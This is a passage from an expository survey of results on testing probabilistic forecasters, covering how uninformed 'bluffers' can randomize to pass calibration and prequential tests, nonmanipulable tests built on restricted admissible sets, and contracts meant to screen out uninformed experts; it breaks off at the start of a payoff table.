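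A tester might require the average forecast to match the long-run share of rainy days. *Manipulability of Future-Independent Tests* (Olszewski and Sandroni, 2008) shows that an uninformed forecaster can pass this test without randomizing his forecasts. He keeps a running total of his forecasts minus the outcomes, counting rain as 1 and no rain as 0. He forecasts 50% when the total is zero, 100% when it is negative and 0% when it is positive. From the first day on, the total is always plus or minus one half, so his average forecast differs from the share of rainy days by 0.5 percentage points after 100 days and by 0.005 percentage points after 10,000 days.

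An uninformed forecaster can also pass harder tests, but he has to randomize his forecasts. Shmaya (2008), in *Many inspections are manipulable*, proves that if a prequential test accepts the truth with probability 1 − ε, he can pass with probability as close to 1 − ε as he likes, whatever the data. This holds even if the verdict depends on the entire infinite record, where the minimax argument for tests with a deadline doesn't work.

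Shmaya instead uses a game in which, each day, the forecaster announces a probability while Nature chooses rain or no rain, and then each sees what the other did. The forecaster wins if the infinite record passes the test. Nature may react to his earlier forecasts, which real weather cannot do, so a strategy that works against Nature also works against the weather. As in the proofs for calibration and finite tests, he would pass with probability at least 1 − ε if he knew Nature's strategy. A theorem Donald Martin proved in 1998 implies that the forecaster also has a single randomized strategy that does almost as well against everything Nature might do. The proof does not show how to find that strategy.

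Martin's theorem applies to *Borel* tests, whose rules use "and", "or" and "not", possibly infinitely many times, to combine conditions that each concern finitely many days. Calibration tests are Borel tests. Shmaya proved that some non-Borel tests resist manipulation, but the proof relies on the axiom of choice and does not give the tester a procedure to follow.

Asking for longer forecasts doesn't help either. A forecaster who gives probabilities each morning for every possible sequence of weather over the next week, or the next century, can still pass the test without knowing anything about the weather. This result relies on a more general theorem about games, which Shmaya proved in *The determinacy of infinite games with eventual perfect monitoring* (2009).

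### A whole law, but no use of its later predictions

The tester could ask for a whole law and still judge it only by its forecasts for the days so far. A test is *future-independent* if, whenever it rejects a law on some day, it would also reject any other law with the same forecasts up to that day. The tester may check what the law would have forecast if last Tuesday had been dry, but not its forecasts for next month. She has no deadline for rejecting the law.

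Olszewski and Sandroni prove that an uninformed forecaster can manipulate every future-independent test that accepts the truth. The same is true if the tester may look a fixed number of days ahead. Their theorem covers tests that use forecasts for histories that never occurred. Shmaya's theorem does not cover those tests, but it does cover tests that never reach a verdict in finite time, which theirs does not.

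A test that accepts the truth can resist manipulation only if it uses predictions for which there are no data yet. For example, a tester might reject a law today partly because it predicts that rain tomorrow would be followed by rain the day after.

How much information the tester collects matters less than whether it concerns the unlimited future. In an example from Shmaya, the forecaster gives only one number each morning, the probability that infinitely many days will be rainy. He passes if his numbers approach 100% when infinitely many days are rainy, or 0% when only finitely many are. An informed forecaster passes with probability one, because the correct probabilities of such an event approach the right answer as the record grows.

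An uninformed forecaster can't guarantee himself more than an even chance of passing. Suppose he had a lottery that did better. If Nature knew the lottery, it could keep the weather dry until his number was more likely than not to be below 50%. This has to happen eventually, because otherwise he would have at most an even chance of passing if it never rained again. Nature could then make it rain for one day and repeat the process forever. There would be infinitely many rainy days, but with probability at least one half his number would drop below 50% infinitely often, and he would fail.

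### Asking for a small set of sequences

Dekel and Feinberg (2005), in *Non-Bayesian Testing of a Stochastic Prediction*, gave the first nonmanipulable test of whole laws. The test assigns each law a set of sequences that has probability one under that law but is small in another sense. The forecaster passes only if the observed weather sequence is in the set for his law.

This other sense comes from topology. A set of sequences is *nowhere dense* if any finite history can be followed by a finite run of weather that rules out the set, whatever happens later. A set is topologically small if countably many nowhere dense sets cover it. Suppose the forecaster announces a fair coin. His set could contain all the sequences in which half the days are rainy in the long run. In each of these sequences, the share of rainy days stays between 40% and 60% from some day onwards. For any starting day, the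 sequences that do this form a nowhere dense set, since a long enough wet spell would push the share above 60%. There are countably many starting days, so the whole set is topologically small, although a fair coin produces a sequence in it with probability one.

Dekel and Feinberg show that a forecaster who always reports the same wrong law is certain to fail such a test, except when the true law belongs to a topologically small set of laws. A forecaster who chooses his report by lottery can still manipulate some tests of this kind, so Dekel and Feinberg modify the test to resist every lottery. Their proof assumes the continuum hypothesis, a statement about the sizes of infinite sets that can be neither proved nor refuted from the usual axioms of mathematics. According to Olszewski and Sandroni, this assumption makes the test hard to apply even in easy cases. For example, if the forecaster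 said that rain followed the tosses of a fair coin, and it then rained every day except every third day, no researcher could work out whether the test would reject him.

### A test that resists every lottery

In *A nonmanipulable test*, Olszewski and Sandroni avoid the continuum hypothesis by giving an explicit rule. It works as follows:

1. The tester lists all the sequences with only finitely many rainy days, in order of their last rainy day. The first is dry forever, and the second has rain on day 1 only.
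2. The forecaster announces a law. For the *i*th sequence on the list and each level *k* = 1, 2, 3 and so on, the tester sets an alarm date. This is the first day by which the law gives a probability of at most 1/2^(*k*+*i*) to weather that matches the sequence up to that day and departs from it later.
3. The level-*k* alarm goes off if the weather matches any listed sequence up to its alarm date for that level.
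4. The tester rejects the law if the alarms go off at every level, unless the weather turns out to be one of the listed sequences.

An alarm date always exists, because the chance that the weather follows a given sequence up to some date and departs from it later shrinks to zero as that date gets later. If the forecaster announces a fair coin, the alarm date is day *k* + *i*. The level-3 alarm then goes off if the first four days are dry, or if it rains on day 1 and the next four days are dry.

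An informed forecaster almost never sets off the high-level alarms. The tester exempts the listed sequences, and the probability under the forecaster's law that any other sequence sets off a level-*k* alarm is at most 1/2^(*k*+1) + 1/2^(*k*+2) + … = 1/2^*k*. At level 10 this is less than one in a thousand. The probability that the alarms go off at every level is therefore zero, so he passes with probability one.

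An uninformed forecaster could try to postpone the alarms, but every law he might draw has some alarm date for each sequence and level. If he announces that the first million days will certainly be dry, the alarm date for the dry-forever sequence will be at least a million days away, unless his law says it will never rain at all. Because each of these dates is finite, though, for any lottery there is a day by which the alarm date has passed for 99% of his draws, and a later day by which it has passed for 99.9%.

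Nature can use these dates to defeat him. It keeps the weather dry until the level-1 alarm has gone off for nearly every law he might have drawn, then sends a rainy day. The weather so far, followed by endless dry days, is another sequence on the list, so Nature follows it until the level-2 alarm has gone off for an even larger share of his possible laws, sends another rainy day, and continues in the same way. If the share that escapes shrinks quickly enough from level to level, the law he drew has probability zero of escaping infinitely many alarms. A high-level alarm also sets off all the lower ones, so he fails with probability one.

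The alarm dates depend on predictions about the unlimited future. Suppose two laws both give a 50% chance of rain on each of the first ten days. The first keeps that chance at 50% forever, and the second drops it to zero from day 11 on. If it never rains at all, the alarm date at level 20 is day 21 under the first law and day 10 under the second. A tester who had seen only the first ten forecasts could not tell which date to use.

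The test as described needs an infinite record, but Olszewski and Sandroni show that the tester can reject in finite time if she accepts a small risk of rejecting an informed forecaster. For example, she could use only the level-5 alarm and reject the law once the weather has passed an alarm date and then departed from the listed sequence. An informed forecaster would fail with probability at most 1/32, and no lottery would protect an uninformed one against every sequence. But she may never be able to declare that a forecaster has passed.

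Passing the test is also weak evidence that a law is accurate. Suppose the forecaster announces that each day's weather is a fair coin toss, and the weather alternates between rain and dry days forever. Each listed sequence eventually becomes dry for good, and the alternating weather departs from each one before its alarm date. The forecaster therefore passes, even though the alternating pattern is easy to predict. The tester can fix this case by adding a calibration check on the days that follow rain. Olszewski and Sandroni point out that because their test passes a true law with probability one, combining it with another test does not increase the risk of rejecting an informed forecaster. They do not confidently recommend their test, because nobody has studied such tests extensively and they may have other undesirable properties.

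### How often would a bluffer fail?

An uninformed forecaster's guarantee holds up to any date he chooses, even against a nonmanipulable test, so rejection can come arbitrarily late. But he has to get the odds of his lottery exactly right. In *Strategic Manipulation of Empirical Tests*, Olszewski and Sandroni consider a series of lotteries that delay rejection longer and longer. Some of these lotteries get closer and closer to a limiting lottery, which can fail fairly soon on some sequences.

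The size of the set of sequences that expose him depends on how one measures it. Under the test with the alarms, this set is topologically large for every lottery: only a topologically small set of sequences lies outside it. So whatever has happened to date, the weather could still take a course that exposes him, though such a course need not be likely. Suppose he announced a fair coin and it rains on day 10. A dry spell that starts the next day must last more than 500 days to set off the level-10 alarm. To expose him, the weather must keep producing ever longer spells of this sort, or similar imitations of listed sequences, forever. If the chance of rain really is 50% every day, the probability of this is zero.

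Olszewski and Sandroni prove that this problem affects every test that accepts the truth with high probability. For any finite list of laws, the forecaster can choose a lottery that is likely to pass on a set of sequences whose probability under each law on the list is as close to one as he wishes. If the test passes every true law with probability one, he can simply report the average of the laws on the list. Failure has probability zero under the average, and therefore under each law in it.

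These results are consistent with the claim that the test is nonmanipulable, because the order of choice matters. Once the forecaster has fixed his lottery, some weather would make him fail. But if he first names the laws he considers possible, he can choose a report that passes under all of them. A forecaster with a prior belief can do the same by reporting the average of the laws, weighted by how likely he thinks each one is. He then expects to pass with certainty.

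Dekel and Feinberg found a similar weakness in their own test. If the true law gives each sequence a probability of zero, as a fair coin does, the sequences on which a bluffer is guaranteed to fail also have a total probability of zero. Their result also applies to outcomes more general than daily weather, such as a single number between 0 and 1. It therefore suggests that one data point can reveal something about whether a predicted distribution is correct, which they thought might be too strong a conclusion.

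### When the order of the days does not matter

Daily forecasts can be enough if the tester knows more about the weather. A law is *exchangeable* if rearranging the days does not change a sequence's probability, so one rainy day followed by two dry ones is as likely as two dry days followed by a rainy one. By a theorem of Bruno de Finetti, any such law is equivalent to drawing a coin's bias once from some distribution and then tossing that coin every day.

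In *A prequential test for exchangeable theories*, Sandroni and Shmaya show that a tester with unlimited daily forecasts can learn the forecaster's distribution over the bias, the daily chance of rain. Suppose one forecaster thinks the bias is equally likely to be 90% or 10%, and another considers every bias equally likely. Both say 50% on the first day. If it rains, the first says 82% for the second day and the other says 67%. If it rains again, they say 89% and 75%. Each forecast gives the tester one more fact about the distribution, such as the average squared bias, and the infinite list of these facts determines it completely. She can then work out what the forecaster would have said after any other history. She can also learn the actual bias from the long-run share of rainy days.

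The tester now has a distribution and one number drawn from it, so she can use a version of the alarm test with biases in place of weather sequences. An informed forecaster passes this test with probability one, but an uninformed forecaster cannot protect himself against all exchangeable laws by randomizing over them. Shmaya's theorem about daily forecasts does not apply, because the only laws the test needs to accept are exchangeable ones.

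The impossibility result still holds with finite data. After a million days, the tester would usually know the bias to within about a tenth of a percentage point, but an uninformed forecaster could still manipulate any finite test that accepts every true exchangeable law. Sandroni and Shmaya also warn that their result does not give the probability of exposing an uninformed forecaster, because they too measure the set of laws on which he fails by its topological size.

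Their test can separate forecasters whose predictions eventually become almost the same. If it has rained on 900 of the first 1,000 days, a forecaster who started by treating every bias as equally likely says 89.9%, and one who knew the bias was 90% or 10% says 90%. Anyone can learn to forecast exchangeable weather this way, but a tester with unlimited data can still use the early forecasts to catch a bluffer. If she must accept every possible law, an uninformed forecaster can pass any Borel prequential test that accepts the truth, even though no method of learning brings him close to the true probabilities under every law.

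## When does limiting the allowed forecasts make a test work?

Sandroni's impossibility theorem assumes that the tester must accept the true law whatever it is. Few testers know so little that they need to allow every law. Most empirical studies, as Pomatto points out, start from a specific model with a limited number of unknown quantities. A tester with such a model can announce an *admissible set* of laws she is willing to consider (many papers call it a paradigm) and reject any other report at once. This helps her reject bluffers, but it also introduces a new error, because an informed forecaster who reports the true law fails before any data arrive if that law lies outside the set.

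Suppose the tester knows that a coin's chance of heads is 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% on every toss. The forecaster names one of these five values and passes if it is the closest to the share of heads in 400 tosses. An informed forecaster passes more than 99.9% of the time. Even with a fair coin, the share of heads would have to be four standard deviations from 50% before another value came closer. A bluffer who picks one of the five at random passes about one time in five, whichever value is true. As in the earlier example with two possible laws, no other way of randomizing guarantees him a higher chance of passing.

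Allowing more biases makes bluffing harder, but the test then needs more tosses. If the coin's bias could be any whole-number percentage from 1% to 99%, the bluffer could guarantee himself only about a 1% chance of passing, and the tester would need about 160,000 tosses to tell neighbouring biases apart as reliably as before.

### Admitting averages

Now suppose someone drew the coin at random from a bag containing one coin of each of the five biases. The forecaster knows this, but not which coin was drawn. He should report the average of the five laws, which gives heads a 50% chance on the first toss and then adjusts as the tosses come in. To accept the truth in this case too, a tester must allow the average as a forecast and reject it with a probability of at most, say, 1%. That probability is the mean of the rejection probabilities under the five coins, so none of the five can exceed 5%.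 A bluffer who knows nothing about the draw can therefore report the average and pass with a probability of at least 95%, whichever coin is in use.

A set of laws is *convex* if it contains every weighted average of its members. It is *compact* if it contains every law that its members can approximate arbitrarily closely over any finite stretch of data. Olszewski and Sandroni prove that the impossibility result holds for every admissible set that is convex and compact. The minimax proof still works because any lottery Nature might use over the admissible laws is itself an admissible law, which the forecaster could report.

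They also describe a large non-convex set for which a test works. The tester admits a law only if the average squared distance between its daily forecasts and 50% is above a threshold, whatever the weather does. With a threshold of 0.05 over 100 days, a forecaster may say 75% every day, which gives 0.0625, but not 70%, which gives 0.04. He passes if his law gave the observed weather at least 20 times the probability that fair coin tosses would have given it. If the chance of rain really is 75% every day and he says so, he needs at least 66 rainy days, which has a probability of about 98%. With enough days, an informed forecaster is likely to pass under every law in the set.

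A bluffer has no such assurance. If all sequences of 100 days were equally likely, the ratio of his law's probability to the fair coin's would average at most 1, so it can reach 20 on at most one sequence in 20. This is true of every law he might draw, so whatever lottery he uses to draw one, there is at least one sequence on which he passes with a probability of 5% or less. The law that predicts that sequence is admissible, since all its forecasts are 0% or 100%. If it is the true law, he will probably fail. The equal average of all these single-sequence laws is the fair coin, which the tester has banned.

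The set excludes little, in the topological sense of the last section, once the record is long. Olszewski and Sandroni add that someone who knows only that the true law is in the set could not infer that law from the data, so an informed forecaster can still tell her something new. But the test rejects any expert whose subject really is close to a coin toss, and on many hard questions an honest forecast stays near 50%.

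### How far an average can get from the set

Pomatto found a general condition for when such a restriction works. He calls an admissible set *testable* if, for every ε > 0, there is a finite test that informed forecasters pass with probability at least 1 − ε and that every bluffer, whatever lottery he uses, passes with probability at most ε under at least one law in the set.

The condition uses the *total-variation distance* between two laws, which is the largest gap between the probabilities they give to the same event. For a single toss, coins with a 50% and a 70% chance of heads are 0.2 apart. For an endless series of tosses they are 1 apart, because the event that the long-run share of heads is 70% has probability 1 under the second coin and 0 under the first.

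An outside observer who does not know which admissible law is true forecasts with the average of the laws, weighted by her prior over the set. Pomatto proved that the set is testable exactly when, for every ε above zero, some prior gives an average whose distance from every law in the set is at least 1 − ε. (The prior may also include laws that members of the set approximate.) Her uncertainty then leads her to a forecast that no one reporting an admissible law would make.

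For the five coins, the best prior gives them equal weights. The average then gives a 20% chance to the event that the long-run share of heads is 70%, while the 70% coin gives it 100%, so the distance between them is 0.8. The distance to each of the other four coins is also 0.8, and any other weights would bring the average closer to at least one coin. The five coins are therefore 0.2 short of full testability, which matches the bluffer's one chance in five. More generally, if *d* is the greatest distance from the set that an average can reach, Pomatto's proof implies that a bluffer can guarantee himself a chance of at least about 1 − ε − *d* of passing any finite test that accepts the truth with probability 1 − ε.

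If the tester allows every coin with a fixed bias, the set is testable. The average of these coins under a uniform prior gives zero probability to any exact long-run share, such as 70%, whereas the coin with that bias gives it probability 1. The average is therefore at distance 1 from every coin. If she also allows every mixture of coins, the set becomes the exchangeable laws. The average under any prior is then another mixture, which is already in the set, so the distance is zero and bluffers can manipulate every finite test that accepts the truth.

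A set that is not convex may still not be testable. Pomatto gives the example of a tester who rules out only the laws that put the chance of rain on the first day between 25% and 75%. The set of allowed laws is not convex, since 10% and 90% average to 50%. But any average of allowed laws becomes allowed if its first forecast is moved by at most slightly more than 25 percentage points and the rest are left alone. Every average is therefore within 0.25 of the set, so a bluffer can pass nearly three times in four.

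Convex sets can also be testable if they are not compact. *A prequential test for exchangeable theories* considers the mixtures of finitely many coins. A weighted average of two such mixtures is another one, so the set is convex. The uniform mixture over all biases is at distance 1 from each of them, because it gives zero probability to any finite list of long-run frequencies of heads, so the set is testable by Pomatto's theorem. However, the tester must be free to set a later deadline for a more complicated report. With a single deadline of 100 tosses she would fail, because a suitable mixture of 51 biases gives every sequence of 100 tosses the same probability as the uniform mixture.

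Shrinking the set of allowed laws does not necessarily help the tester, even when the set is built around a good model. Economists following Lars Hansen and Thomas Sargent often start with a baseline law as a first guess and consider all laws close to it, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the expected logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities that two laws give to the data. Pomatto shows that such a set is never testable, because averages of laws near the baseline also stay near it. For example, if the baseline is 100 fair coin tosses and the limit on the divergence is 0.1, the set includes coins with a fixed probability of heads between about 48% and 52%. If the test rejects true laws at most 1% of the time, a bluffer who reports the baseline passes with a probability of at least 68% under every law in the set.

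A testable set needs laws that differ sharply from one another in the long run. One example is the set of *Markov* laws, in which the chance of rain depends only on the previous day's weather. Each law fixes how often rain follows rain in the long run, and a prior that spreads its weight smoothly gives every exact frequency zero probability.

Pomatto also asks how little a tester can exclude. She can choose any law as a benchmark and ban only the laws whose distance from it is at most 1 − ε. The remaining set allows a test with an error rate of ε on both sides, and no larger testable set contains it. Even this ban can be wide. If the benchmark is the fair coin and ε is 5%, she bans every law within 0.95 of it, including many that she could distinguish from fair tosses with considerable confidence given a long record.

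### Beating a fictitious Bayesian

Pomatto's theorem also gives the tester a usable rule. She constructs a fictitious Bayesian forecaster who starts from a suitable prior over the admissible set and updates it as the data come in. The real forecaster passes if his law is admissible and gave the observed data a higher probability than the fictitious forecaster did. When any law was allowed, bluffers could beat this likelihood-ratio test by reporting the fictitious forecaster's law with one sequence removed, but that report is no longer admissible.

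Take 100 tosses of a coin with an unknown fixed bias and a uniform prior over the bias. The fictitious forecaster then considers every number of heads from 0 to 100 equally likely and gives each a probability of 1/101. It follows that someone who reports a fixed bias passes if he gave the actual number of heads a probability above 1/101. If 70 heads come up, the results are:

| Report | Probability of the data, relative to the benchmark | Verdict |
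|---|---|---|
| 70% on every toss | 8.8 | pass |
| 60% on every toss | 1.01 | pass |
| 50% on every toss | 0.002 | fail |
| Uniform average over all biases | 1 | fail |

A forecaster who says 70% passes if 100 tosses give between 61 and 79 heads. The probability of passing is about 96% if 70% is the true bias, and 19/101, or about 19%, under the uniform average. The difference of 77 percentage points is the total-variation distance between the two laws over 100 tosses, because the sequences that pass are exactly those that are more likely under the 70% bias than under the uniform average.

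The same fact explains why the test works. If an admissible law is more than 1 − ε away from the benchmark, its passing sequences have probability above 1 − ε under that law and below ε under the benchmark. So if the data came from the benchmark, a bluffer's chance of passing would be below ε whichever law he drew. Because the benchmark is an average of admissible laws, his chance of passing under it is the average of his chances under them, so it must be below ε for at least one of them.

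With 100 tosses, each fixed-bias report passes on at most 21 of the 101 possible numbers of heads, so a forecaster cannot guarantee himself more than about a 21% chance of passing, however he randomizes among such reports. After 10,000 tosses this limit falls to about 3%, while an informed forecaster passes about 99.7% of the time. The tester needs only the probability that the forecaster gave to the sequence of tosses that occurred, which she can get by multiplying his daily forecasts. Pomatto shows that when all reports share one deadline, any testable set can still be tested using only prequential tests.

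Pomatto proves that some likelihood-ratio test gives bluffers the lowest guaranteed chance of passing that any test can achieve, given the admissible set, the number of observations for each report and the minimum chance that an informed forecaster must have of passing. The test's prior has to be chosen to achieve this minimum, and the ratio needed to pass may differ from 1 and vary with the report.

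His proof builds on the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a classical result on how best to decide between two given hypotheses. The forecaster's report and the benchmark replace the two hypotheses. Unlike in the lemma, a strategic forecaster chooses the report, and the tester has to choose a benchmark that works against all the forecaster's lotteries. His result holds even for sets that are not testable, although the best test may then be almost worthless.

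### Honest uncertainty

The last row of the table shows a serious drawback. An honest forecaster who has no idea of the bias should report the uniform average. That is the benchmark itself, so his ratio is always exactly 1 and he fails, like the expert in the earlier example who correctly reported a fair coin. Letting ties pass would not help, because any bluffer could then copy the benchmark, and the tester could not tell him from the honest forecaster.

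The test also rejects forecasters who know something about the coin, which seems less fair than failing one who knows nothing. Suppose a forecaster starts with no idea of the bias and then privately sees seven heads in ten tosses. His honest law for the next 100 tosses is a mixture that favours biases around 70% without ruling out 50% or 85%. If 70 heads came up, the data would be 2.8 times as probable under this law as under the benchmark. But the law doesn't specify a single fixed bias, so the tester rejects it at once. To be considered, he has to claim a certainty he doesn't have. If he says 70%, by his own beliefs he has only about a 49% chance of passing.

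Better knowledge may not be enough either. Pomatto shows that for fixed-bias coins, with enough data, the test can deter even a forecaster who worries only about laws near some reference law. Suppose a forecaster knows that the bias is between 69% and 71%. After a million tosses, a report passes only if it is within about 0.17 percentage points of the share of heads, so he can guarantee only about a one-in-six chance of passing. This result helps a tester who fears that bluffers are less cautious than the worst-case assumption implies, but it also means the test can deter an expert who has measured the bias to within a percentage point, which would be more than enough for most purposes.

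Stewart (2009), in *Nonmanipulable Bayesian Testing*, makes a case for accepting such losses. He argues that a tester would insist on accepting the truth under every possible law only if she were extremely averse to unknown odds. His tester has a prior of her own, and she is willing to reject some informed forecasters as long as she thinks such cases unlikely. She passes a forecaster if two conditions hold in the long run:

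- The probability he gave to the data stays above the probability she gave to it.
- The squared differences between his daily forecasts and hers add up to infinity.

Without the second condition, a bluffer could depart from her forecasts until he happened to be ahead and then copy her forever. With it, he fails with probability one under her prior, whatever lottery he uses. This is stronger than a guarantee that he fails under some law, but it depends on how good her prior is.

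The second condition makes an informed forecaster fail if the tester learns the truth quickly. If she knows that the coin has one of the five biases, she soon becomes almost certain which it is, so her forecasts approach his and he fails. If she starts with a uniform prior over all biases, her squared error shrinks only in proportion to one over the number of tosses, so the errors add up to infinity and he passes. Stewart argues that rejecting an informed forecaster in the first case does little harm, because a tester who is already close to the truth has little to gain from him. That is plausible if she cares mainly about the distant future, but if she has to decide after ten tosses, the expert could have helped her a great deal.

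An expert who is still uncertain may also be able to learn more. For example, the forecaster who watched ten tosses could toss the coin a few thousand more times before he names a bias. Whitmeyer and Zhang (2023) argue in *Redeeming Falsifiability?* that if the expert can learn more, payments based on a theory's observed performance can separate him from a non-expert, who doesn't know even the best current belief about which law is true.

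The tester can also give a forecaster time to learn after he reports. Al-Najjar, Sandroni and colleagues (2010), in *Testing theories with learnable and predictive representations*, ask him to name a date by which he will have learned enough to make a sharp prediction about future frequencies. Their admissible set contains laws whose long-run patterns a forecaster can learn from the data and then use to predict. These include most of the standard processes in statistics. An informed forecaster passes the test, and an uninformed one cannot manipulate it.

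A forecaster who reports the uniform mixture of coins could promise to predict the long-run share of heads after seeing 10,000 tosses, when he would typically be within half a percentage point of it. His initial uncertainty no longer counts against him, because he is judged on his forecasts after the date he chose. A bluffer could make the same promise and learn from the tosses, but he cannot be sure that the pattern will last. The process might produce heads half the time for 10,000 tosses and 90% of the time after that, in which case someone who knew this law would have chosen a later date.

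The set that Al-Najjar and colleagues use is convex, and Pomatto cites it as evidence that convex sets can be testable. It includes the mixtures of coins, which are not testable by themselves. A bluffer who faces only coins can be sure of learning the bias as he goes along, but he loses that guarantee once the tester also allows processes that change. The drawback is that the tester has to wait until a date the forecaster chooses.

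## Can a contract with a penalty make uninformed forecasters stay away?

A penalty can deter uninformed forecasters before any data arrive, and if it works, the tester never has to collect it from them.

Randomizing can defeat contracts as well as tests. In *Contracts and uncertainty*, Olszewski and Sandroni give an example in which a forecaster who calls an event certain gains 1.1 if it happens and pays 0.4 if it does not. One who calls it impossible gains 1.1 if it does not happen and pays 0.4 if it does. Less extreme reports have larger stakes. For example, someone who says 60% gains 1.26 or pays 1.04. An informed forecaster expects to gain at least 0.1 whatever the true probability is. An uninformed forecaster who judges the contract by its worst case would stay away if he had to choose a single report, because any report could lose him at least 0.4. If he tosses a coin to choose between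 "certain" and "impossible", however, he expects to gain 0.35 whether or not the event happens.

Whitmeyer and Zhang (2023) give a short argument that if a contract is worth accepting for an informed forecaster under every possible law, an uninformed forecaster will accept it too. An uninformed forecaster with a prior belief averages the laws, and the average is itself a law that an informed forecaster might know to be true. That informed forecaster would accept the contract, and the uninformed one expects the same payoff from the same report, so he also accepts. A worst-case forecaster accepts as well, because he can guarantee himself the payoff he would expect under the least attractive prior, and the contract is worth accepting under every prior.

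Olszewski and Sandroni's original theorem holds for forecasters with any attitude to risk, even if the informed forecaster knows the probability only approximately. They extend it to contracts that run for many periods, as long as the payments are bounded and the forecaster cares less about payments in the distant future.

### Asking for a claim that data could refute

The philosopher Karl Popper held that a scientific theory must be *falsifiable*, meaning that some possible observation would contradict it. A tester could apply this idea by requiring the forecaster to declare some outcome impossible. She pays him *u* for doing so and fines him *d* if that outcome occurs. *Falsifiability* (Olszewski and Sandroni, 2008) shows that this contract doesn't deter uninformed forecasters.

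Suppose a ball will be drawn from an urn, and there are ten possible colours. A forecaster receives 1.2 for naming a colour and pays a fine of 10 if that colour is drawn. An expert who has seen inside the urn names the rarest colour, which has a probability of at most 10%, so he expects to gain at least 0.2. A bluffer who picks one of the ten colours at random has exactly a 10% chance of being fined, whatever is in the urn, so he also expects to gain 0.2. If the tester cuts the reward below 1 to keep the bluffer out, she also drives away an expert whose urn contains equal numbers of every colour.

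With a long record, she could require the forecaster's law to rule out some future outcome at every point. For daily weather, a bluffer can pick a ten-day pattern of rainy and dry days at random and declare it impossible for the first ten days, then do the same with an eleven-day pattern for the next eleven days, and so on. The chance that the weather ever matches a pattern he ruled out is at most 1/1,024 + 1/2,048 + …, or 1/512. He can make this chance as small as he likes by starting with a longer pattern, so he accepts the contract however large the fine is compared with the reward.

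A contract that only pays for success is no better. In a *verification contract*, the forecaster may pay something at the start but can only receive money after that. Olszewski and Sandroni prove that if such a contract attracts informed forecasters and payments in the distant future are small, it also attracts worst-case bluffers. Such a contract also gives a worst-case forecaster no reason to study. Suppose the tester pays 1 if the data pass a test that accepts the truth with probability 95%. Knowing the true law guarantees the forecaster an expected payment of only 0.95, and he can get almost that much by choosing his report at random, so he would not pay even a small amount to learn the law.

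In a *refutation contract*, the forecaster is paid at the start and can only lose money after that. With unlimited data, some of these contracts deter a worst-case bluffer. Olszewski and Sandroni illustrate this with Popper's example, the claim that all swans are white. The tester watches one swan a day and pays the forecaster, say, 0.1 for a law. She then finds a number *m* such that his law gives a probability of at most 5% to the first non-white swan appearing after *m* or more white ones. If this happens, he pays her 1.

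An informed forecaster expects to gain at least 0.05. A bluffer may pick his law at random, but whatever lottery he uses, some run of white swans exceeds *m* with probability at least 90%. If a black swan appears after that run, his expected payoff is at most 0.1 − 0.9 = −0.8, so a bluffer who judges the contract by its worst case refuses it.

The contract deters only a bluffer who gives weight to that black swan however late it comes. A bluffer who discounts the future heavily enough will accept the contract, by the theorem in *Contracts and uncertainty*. Anyone with a prior over the possible laws will also accept, because he can report the average of those laws under his prior and expect to gain 0.05, as the expert does.

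### A gap between the possible laws

Whitmeyer and Zhang's short argument assumes that an expert could know the average of the laws. Babaioff, Blumrosen and colleagues (2011), in *Only Valuable Experts Can Be Valued*, study the case where no expert could. Suppose the tester knows that the chance of rain tomorrow is either 10% or 90%. A bluffer who is unsure which is right believes the chance is somewhere in between, such as 50%. No expert believes 50%, so the tester can offer terms under which anyone who does expects to lose money.

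The entry fee in the earlier example with these two chances kept out only people with fairly uncertain beliefs. A bet keeps out more people. The forecaster predicts rain or no rain, wins 1 if he is right and pays 8.9 if he is wrong. An informed forecaster is right 90% of the time and expects to gain 0.01. An uninformed forecaster who puts the chance of rain at 80% expects to lose 0.98. He would accept the bet only if he were about 99.9% sure which of the two chances is correct.

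The contract stops working if the chance of rain could also be somewhere between 10% and 90%, such as 20%. An uninformed forecaster who gives a weight of 7/8 to the 10% law and 1/8 to the 90% law also believes the chance of rain is 20%. He expects the same payoff from every report as an expert who knows that 20% is right, so any terms that attract the expert also attract him. Babaioff and colleagues give fairly tight conditions on which sets of laws allow screening, which relate to whether the set is convex.

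They also argue that the tester should not mind losing some experts, because knowing a hidden probability does not make an expert valuable. If their conditions fail, they say, an expert may be unable to tell the tester anything that would improve her decision. A farmer who already plans for a 50% chance of rain gains little from an expert who knows that it is 50%. This view seems a bit too strict, since the expert could at least save the farmer from paying for more research. The larger problem is that on many questions the tester has no grounds for ruling out intermediate probabilities.

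If a tester cannot rely on a gap, she could write contracts that make two experts compete, as Barreras and Riascos propose, or look for a different kind of expertise.

### Paying for the ability to find out

In Whitmeyer and Zhang's model, an expert may have the same belief about tomorrow's weather as a bluffer when he signs the contract, but he can carry out a study before he reports. The tester therefore has to attract someone who expects to learn, and she can do so with terms that are a bad deal for anyone who keeps his current belief.

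The contract resembles the falsifiability contract. The forecaster receives *u*, names the outcome he thinks least likely, and loses *d* if it occurs. Someone who cannot learn anything accepts if he gives that outcome a probability below *u*/*d*.

The main example has two outcomes, rain and no rain, and two possible laws. One law gives rain a probability of 3/4, and the other gives it a probability of 1/4. The expert can run a pilot study that identifies the true law three times in four. Suppose the study costs him 1, the reward *u* is 9.5 and the penalty *d* is 20.

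An uninformed forecaster who thinks the two laws are equally likely gives rain a 50% chance. His expected payoff is 9.5 − 10 = −0.5 whichever outcome he names, so he refuses the contract.

If the expert runs the study and it favours the rainy law, he puts that law at 75%. The chance of rain is then 3/4 × 3/4 + 1/4 × 1/4 = 5/8, so he names "no rain", which has a 3/8 chance. If the study favours the dry law, he names "rain", which then also has a 3/8 chance. Either way, his expected penalty is 20 × 3/8 = 7.5. After paying for the study, he expects to gain 9.5 − 7.5 − 1 = 1, so he accepts.

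The expert's gain does not depend on what he believed at the start. If the rainy law is true, he names "no rain" with probability 3/4 and "rain" with probability 1/4, so the outcome he names occurs with probability 3/4 × 1/4 + 1/4 × 3/4, again 3/8. The probability is the same if the dry law is true. An expert who judges the contract by its worst case would therefore accept it, while a bluffer who judges it the same way would refuse, because he can guarantee himself only −0.5.

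This differs from the earlier result that a worst-case forecaster won't pay to learn, because here the tester knows that neither law is fifty-fifty. If a fifty-fifty law were also possible, the worst case would be to pay for a study and discover that the two outcomes were equally likely.

### The beliefs that the contract misses

A bluffer refuses the contract only if his belief is close to even odds, so a weak hunch is enough for him to accept it. Since *u*/*d* is 0.475, he refuses only if he puts the chance of rain between 47.5% and 52.5%, which is the same as putting the probability of each law between 45% and 55%.

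The table shows the expected payoffs for different starting beliefs. Beliefs above 50% give the same payoffs as those equally far below.

| Chance of rain before any study | Expected payoff without the study | Expected payoff if he runs and follows the study |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | −0.5 | +1 |
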